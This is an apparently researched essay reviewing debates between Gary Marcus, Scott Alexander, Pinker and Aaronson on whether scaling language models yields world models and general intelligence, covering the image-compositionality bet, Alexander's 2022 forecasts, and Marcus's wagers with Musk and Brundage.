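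Li and colleagues built on earlier work by Shubham Toshniwal and others, who trained a language model on chess games. The model predicted legal moves with high accuracy and appeared to track the board. ChatGPT's illegal moves are therefore evidence that training on general text did not give it a reliable model of the board, but not that a language model can't learn one by predicting moves.

The problem may have persisted into 2026. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026) reports that language models are barely at novice level on ChessBench, a test of chess skill. According to the post's summary, they lose track of the board and sometimes make illegal moves. But Claude wrote that summary, so it is weak evidence about the best current models.

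No study appears to have run Vafa and colleagues' tests on the largest models of 2026. The nearest substitute is perhaps ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games. Scores on it have risen rapidly, which is hard to explain by models memorising more answers. But the rise doesn't show whether the models represent the games coherently or how well they would cope if the rules changed.

### Pinker and Aaronson on two different questions

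A machine might do everything people can do without working as people do, just as aeroplanes fly without working as birds do. Pinker used this point to separate two questions in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), an exchange of letters published in the same month as the Alexander–Marcus debate. The engineering question is whether enlarging deep-learning models is the way to build better, humanlike AI. The scientific question is whether people think and speak the way such models do.

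Pinker saw Marcus and Davis's prompts mainly as experiments on the scientific question. He didn't think new prompts moved the goalposts, since scientists routinely design finer tests as theories improve. As further evidence, he cited differences between how GPT and children learn language. GPT-3 needed half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children get pretty good at language after three years. Children also need social contact, since the hearing children of deaf parents don't learn to speak from radio and television. And a partly trained GPT doesn't produce anything like baby talk.

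These are strong reasons to doubt that GPT-3 learned language as a child does, and later benchmark scores don't affect them. They are much weaker evidence about what engineers can build, because a company can supply 10,000 years of text if the result is useful enough. Pinker doubted that each larger GPT would avoid its predecessor's blunders, and GPT-4's fifteen passes count against him. He also observed that nobody used GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief except to show off, but that soon stopped being true of its successors.

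Alexander's retests address only the engineering question. His example of the five-year-old and Luria's interviews bear on the scientific question because they are about people. The failures Marcus cites can be evidence on both. A single absurd answer that no person would give is a reason to think that a model works differently from a mind, but only a persistent failure, such as the collapse of the taxi routes after a detour, shows that the difference matters to someone who wants to use the model. Othello-GPT shows that prediction can produce a world model, but not that people acquire theirs in the same way.

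Aaronson thought he and Pinker mostly agreed about GPT-3, including that it did not model the world as humans do. He thought their real disagreement was about general intelligence, an idea Pinker considered meaningless. Pinker saw intelligence as a set of mechanisms for reaching particular goals, not a substance that a machine could have more of. Aaronson replied with a thought experiment about an AI that would say whatever Einstein would say, but think a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours. He argued that such a machine would plainly deserve to be called superintelligent, so whether anyone could build it was an engineering question.

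Pinker answered that AI was not heading in that direction. Einstein pictured physical situations and manipulated equations, whereas the current method would be to train a network on billions of physics problems and hope that it learned the patterns. The orbit study later tried something like this on a small scale, and the result was what Pinker would have expected. His objection doesn't defeat Aaronson's example, because Aaronson's Einstein could be a neuron-by-neuron simulation of a brain, which would inherit the brain's way of finding theories. But that makes the example an argument that superintelligence is possible, and leaves open whether a larger language model would achieve it.

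## The wagers and forecasts, and how they stand

Alexander won the bet about images that had set off the exchange with Marcus, but it took three years, and he had embarrassingly claimed victory too early. Of the five forecasts he made in June 2022, one has come true and four remain open. Marcus accepted two of the open ones as bets, but both depend on someone building a machine that most people would call an AGI. Marcus also has a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage on what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027.

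### The image bet

When Vitor challenged Alexander in 2022, he said Alexander had expected in 2020 that GPT-like models would have 100 trillion parameters by about 2022. Vitor thought Alexander's optimism about DALL-E 2 was just as naive. The program could usually draw the objects in a request but often combined them wrongly. When Alexander asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, the lipstick tended to end up on the astronaut. This is a failure of compositionality, the way the meaning of a whole depends on its parts and how they are arranged. Vitor suspected that a real solution would require general intelligence.

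The two men bet $100, on terms that Alexander reprinted in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* on Astral Codex Ten. On 1 June 2025, Alexander would choose the best image model either of them could access and have it draw ten pictures for each of five prompts. He would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten pictures was "correct in every particular". Gwern would settle any disagreement.

| Prompt | Imagen, September 2022 (Alexander's marks) | The same pictures (Surge AI's marks) | DALL-E 3, January 2024 (Surge AI) | Imagen 3, December 2024 (Alexander) | GPT-4o, June 2025 (Alexander and Gwern) |
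|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass: a woman in a library, a raven on her shoulder with a key in its mouth | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Oil painting: a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Digital art: a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3D render: an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick | No | No | No | No | Yes |
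| Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Alexander first declared victory in the Astral Codex Ten post *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google had let him try his prompts on Imagen, which would not draw people, so he replaced them with robots. He conceded that the robot in the last picture was only "sort of" a farmer, but counted the picture as a success because the bet had not required a robot. Another Google model, Parti, got two prompts right. It also got a third right, but in its eleventh picture, and only the first ten counted.

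Alexander's readers objected that the pictures weren't good enough. Surge AI then asked ten of its workers to judge each one. Nine approved the best cat picture, but they split five to five on the best llama, whose bell looked more like a globe. None thought the robots looked like farmers. The company also showed workers the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. In the guesses it published, nobody mentioned lipstick, a farmer or a cathedral. This was a good check because people who know the prompt tend to see what they are looking for. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait for the original date.

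Forecasters were also too optimistic. The question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), on the forecasting site Metaculus, shows a 90 per cent forecast that a model would satisfy Surge AI's founder, Edwin Chen, by the end of 2023. The best candidate, OpenAI's DALL-E 3, got two prompts right. In December 2024 a forum user reported that Google's Imagen 3 had got four right, failing only the raven, from at most four pictures per prompt. Alexander counted only three right in what were apparently the same pictures, because he could see no lipstick on the fox. Three would still have been enough, but Chen didn't respond when Alexander asked for a ruling.

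OpenAI's GPT-4o won the bet for Alexander on 1 June 2025, when it drew all five scenes correctly, each on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had clearly won, and accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Gwern had favoured scaling for years, but Vitor and Marcus both conceded that Alexander had won.

### How demanding was the bet?

In a comment on Marcus's blog in 2022, Vitor wrote that he had realised soon after making the bet that counting the best of ten pictures was too generous. A short calculation supports him. If each picture has a probability q of being right, the chance of at least one success in ten is

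1 − (1 − q)¹⁰

For q = 0.1 this is 65 per cent, which gives a 77 per cent chance of passing at least three prompts out of five. So a model that drew nine wrong pictures out of ten would probably have been good enough to win the bet. GPT-4o did much better. Even a model that was right 55 per cent of the time would get all five prompts right on the first try only about one time in twenty.

The bet tested how soon image models would improve. Alexander could choose a model of any design, so his victory doesn't show that size was responsible. Another comment on the same blog suggested a different explanation for the early progress. OpenAI had trained DALL-E 2 to match pictures with captions, which a system can usually do by noticing the words in a caption and ignoring their order. Google had instead connected Imagen to a language model trained on ordinary text, where word order matters a great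 deal. Alexander guessed in June 2022 that "a slightly better language model" would solve most of the problem, and this explanation fits that guess better than it fits a claim about scale.

Vitor conceded the bet but complained about how Alexander had handled it, and Alexander apologised in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*. He admitted that he had changed the terms slightly to get round the models' limitations, claimed victory, and withdrawn the claim, all without consulting Vitor. In his victory post, however, he had written that he and Vitor had agreed to let robots stand in for people.

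### Marcus's harder prompts

Alexander's victory post began by saying the bet was about whether AI would "master image compositionality". Marcus, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, granted that Alexander had won but denied that any AI had mastered compositionality. He accused Alexander of a motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone defends a modest claim (here, that a model could draw five particular scenes) and then takes credit for a bolder one.

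Marcus thought the bet had been stupid from the start, because developers can train a model on many variations of any known problem without solving the general one. He asked GPT-4o to draw five figures lined up on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child holding up a donkey, and a doctor with a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the person had both arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel. When he asked GPT-4o to check its work, it misread the picture. It also made mistakes when he asked it to label the parts of objects.

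He did acknowledge that GPT-4o was "markedly better" than DALL-E 2. Given a new prompt about as hard as those in the bet, GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. That weakens his suggestion that it succeeded only on prompts people had already discussed.

Alexander replied in the open thread that his original post had already answered everything except the point about training data. He said it was trivial to show that GPT-4o could handle new prompts of similar difficulty, and linked to a reader's example. Marcus's frisbee picture supports Alexander on this.

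Alexander and Marcus disagreed less about the harder prompts than their tone suggests. In his post claiming victory, Alexander had shown GPT-4o failing a prompt of his own for a fox wearing lipstick, holding a basketball, and reading a newspaper with a particular headline, with a raven on its shoulder that has a key in its mouth. He compared the failure to a person trying to remember a long request after hearing it once, and thought later systems might overcome it by drawing part of the picture and then checking the prompt again.

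Some arithmetic supports this explanation. If a model gets each requirement in a prompt right with probability r, independently of the others, it satisfies all k of them with probability r^k. At r = 0.95, a prompt with five requirements succeeds 77 per cent of the time, and one with fifteen succeeds 46 per cent of the time. Long prompts would therefore often fail even if the model handled each requirement well.

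But Marcus's prompt was unusual as well as long. Photographs nearly always show dogs with four legs and bicycles with two wheels, so a model that draws what is typical will draw them that way even when a short prompt asks for something else. A fair test would vary length and strangeness separately. If Alexander is right, a model should easily draw a bicycle with no wheels when nothing else is in the picture.

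A reader's experiments in the comments on Astral Codex Ten provide a little evidence. The reader tried slightly altered versions of two prompts that Marcus had complained about in 2022, using ChatGPT's free image generator, probably GPT-4o. It correctly drew a stack of coloured blocks and a horse riding a cowboy, which earlier models had been unable to draw. But it failed on a prompt that included a watch showing 3:20, because it drew almost every watch at ten past ten, as advertisements do. When the reader asked the same chatbot to diagram the watch in computer code, the hands were still wrong but no longer at ten past ten. The reader took this as a sign that it understood the time but had trouble drawing it.

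None of these informal tests used an image model from 2026, and each consists of a few pictures. Marcus also cited poor scores on the second version of ARC-AGI, which includes puzzles about compositionality, but the best score had passed 90 per cent by July 2026. Those puzzles use coloured grids, so the scores are only indirect evidence about image models.

Marcus offered Alexander a new bet, predicting that counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. He did not define "easy", but he had found half a dozen failures in under an hour, which provides a baseline. He could spend another hour testing the best model of December 2027 and compare the number of failures.

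### Alexander's five forecasts

Scott Alexander attached probabilities to five statements in June 2022, and Marcus answered them within days.

| Forecast, shortened | Alexander | Marcus | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Before 2030, a language model based on deep learning is significantly better than those of 2022, by Marcus's admission | 97% | Agreed | True |
| 2. Before 2030, such a model makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning | 66% | No figure; thought the wording too vague | Open, possibly true already |
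| 3. The first widely accepted AGI is a descendant of the deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | No figure; thought "descendant" too soft | Open |
| 4. As 3, with no paradigm shift centred on deliberately added neurosymbolic systems | 66% | 80% that symbol manipulation will have to be part of the mix | Open; Marcus accepted it as a bet |
| 5. As 4, with no further paradigm shift at all | 40% | 90% that a shift is needed; under 20% that scaling existing types of network is enough | Open; Marcus accepted it as a bet |

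Marcus compared his 80 per cent for symbol manipulation with the 34 per cent left over from Alexander's fourth forecast. This overstates how likely Alexander thought a neurosymbolic shift was. The last three forecasts are nested, each adding a condition to the one before, so they divide the possibilities as follows:

- no descent from GPT-3's kind of deep learning: 10%
- descent, with a neurosymbolic paradigm shift: 24%
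- descent, with some other paradigm shift but not that one: 26%
- descent, with no further shift: 40%

Alexander's probability for a neurosymbolic shift was therefore 24 per cent, plus whatever share of the first 10 per cent he would have given to symbolic systems.

Both men thought AGI would probably need a further paradigm shift, so neither should have wanted Alexander's side of the fifth bet at even money. By their own figures, both would have found that bet attractive only if Marcus had staked between $1.50 and $9 for each dollar Alexander staked. The fourth bet would have suited them both at even money. Neither man set a stake or named a judge in his post, so Marcus accepted something closer to a public disagreement than a working bet.

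### Which forecasts can anyone score?

The first forecast was nearly certain, and Marcus had said in his reply that he didn't doubt it. He had met its condition by 2024, having acknowledged that GPT-4 was progress. According to an online profile, *Gary Marcus*, he went further in April 2026 and called the programming assistant Claude Code the biggest advance in AI since the language model.

The second forecast is harder to score. Alexander suggested that a model might meet it by beating a ten-year-old on questions like Marcus's. The five-year-old he tested scored 73 per cent, and GPT-4 later passed all fifteen prompts from his first post, so by this standard the forecast has very probably come true. But "few or no embarrassing errors" is a stricter condition. OpenAI's o1-preview failed half of Davis's eclipse questions in 2024, and whether that is embarrassing depends on whether a ten-year-old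 would have done better. A proper test would give newly written questions to current models and a class of schoolchildren. Marcus objected that "deep learning-based" might describe a system in which deep learning was only one of a dozen mechanisms, so even a success would hardly count against him.

He made a similar complaint about the word "descendant". If the first AGI were half language model and half something like Cyc, a large hand-written database of common-sense facts and rules, each side could claim victory based on its own half.

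The last three forecasts also depend on people agreeing that an AGI exists, and in 2026 they do not. An essay in Nature argued that AGI had already arrived. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that high scores on known tasks don't amount to flexible competence in new ones, and that claims of AGI's arrival had weakened the term's original definition. In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, puts himself 70 to 80 per cent of the way there, while Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, says that AGI exists. Huang's standard was an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

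If people came to accept something like today's leading models as AGI, the third forecast would be true, because those models are transformers that learned to predict text before further training. The fourth would probably depend on whether giving a model code tools counts as a neurosymbolic shift. Alexander and Marcus define a paradigm shift so differently that each could claim to be right about the fifth.

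### The film and the novel

Marcus promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if GPT-10 both understands whole novels and films and is GPT-3 "just bigger".

The first condition dates from 2014, when Marcus proposed in The New Yorker that a program should be able to watch any television show or online video and answer questions about it. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten in 2025, he said of course no system had done this. Readers replied that YouTube already had a button for asking Google's Gemini about a video, though none of them had figures for its accuracy. One pointed out that a fair test would need an unpublished script, because the internet is full of explanations of why the characters in *Breaking Bad* do what they do. The same reader thought a model working from a transcript would miss what the actors convey without words.

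The second condition may be impossible to meet. GPT-3 could only process text, so a version that watches films would need more than extra size. Developers have since added reinforcement learning, tools and longer memory, and they have little reason to build an enormous GPT-3 without them. Even if a current model passed the film test perfectly, Marcus would not have to provide the video he promised. His promise fairly reflects the claim he denied in 2022, that size alone would be enough, but it is a poor test of whether he was right.

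### The offer to Elon Musk

On 30 May 2022 Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. The next day Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet him $100,000 that AGI would not arrive by then. With Davis's help he chose five tasks and predicted that AI would still not be able to do them in 2029. Musk would win if AI could do at least three. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to do all three, since three separate programs would not be general.

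The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, and others soon raised the pool to $500,000. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) described the offer as a way to make public figures stand by their claims. Musk never replied, so no bet was made.

In 2024 Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any individual human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet him a million dollars that it wouldn't be. In *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, Marcus reports that an investor, Damion Hankejh, then offered to raise the stake to ten million. In August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would be superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026) says in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that he offered to bet another million and again heard nothing.

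### The bet with Miles Brundage

Brundage, who left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years there, accepted a bet of this kind. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that December, he and Marcus agreed on ten tasks, four of which also appear in the offer to Musk. They left out cooking so that the result wouldn't depend on progress in robotics.

| Task | Offer to Musk (2029) | Bet with Brundage (end of 2027) |
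|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and explain its characters and plot | Yes | Yes |
| Do the same for a new novel | Yes | Yes |
| Cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen | Yes | No |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language | Yes | Yes |
| Convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a program can check | Yes | Yes |
| Write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts | No | Yes |
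| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours | No | Yes |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | No | Yes |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | No | Yes |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | No | Yes |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | No | Yes |
| Successes needed | 3 of 5 | 8 of 10 |

If AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. In an ordinary bet at those odds, Brundage would need to be at least 91 per cent sure of winning to expect a gain. But each man has promised to donate his own sum either way, so the outcome affects only who chooses the charities.

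A panel of judges with considerable discretion will decide the outcome. They may count a task that no company has bothered to attempt if AI could do it with about a million dollars of computing power and ten weeks of one person's work. The AI may be tailored somewhat to each task, but it can't consist of ten entirely separate systems.

Brundage's bet is hard to win because AI must do at least eight of the ten tasks. Three of them call for prize-winning work with little or no human help, so AI would have to manage at least one of these even if it did the other seven. One reader of the announcement thought that those three tasks went beyond AGI and verged on superintelligence. Marcus could therefore win even if AI already did most intellectual work as well as an ordinary adult. A win for Brundage would be much more informative, and both men agreed in advance that it would be strong evidence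 of general intelligence.

In January 2025, soon after the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning in the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

At the end of 2025 Marcus judged that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, "or maybe any". A review, *2025 in AI predictions*, said AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension task but not any four. In September 2026 Marcus put the number solved at "approximately zero". The judges have not ruled on any task, and Marcus has an interest in a low count, so his estimate is one side's view.

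Zero looks harsh for at least two of them. GPT-6 Astra scored well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Those games are small, but much of the video-game task also involves working out unexplained rules. In mathematics, AI agents have in recent months found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and formal proof checkers have confirmed them. The task in the bet is slightly different, because AI must convert proofs that people have already published. Under a later clarification, AI would have to convert 20 papers from different fields, all correctly. A system that succeeded on 95 per cent of papers would pass this test only 36 per cent of the time.

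A capable but unreliable system could fail many of the other tasks in the same way, since they require code without bugs and briefs with no invented cases. Marcus has chosen tests on which occasional errors count heavily, which is consistent with what he has said about reliability since 2022.

The bet Marcus offered Musk, who ignored it, would probably have been riskier for Marcus than the one Brundage accepted. It required only three successes from AI, none of them prize-winning, and allowed at least a year longer. By November 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 97 per cent chance that AI would manage at least three of Marcus's proposed achievements, apparently the same five as in the Musk offer, before 2030. If they are right and AI still can't do any of the three prize-winning tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will win his bet with Brundage, though he would have lost the one with Musk.
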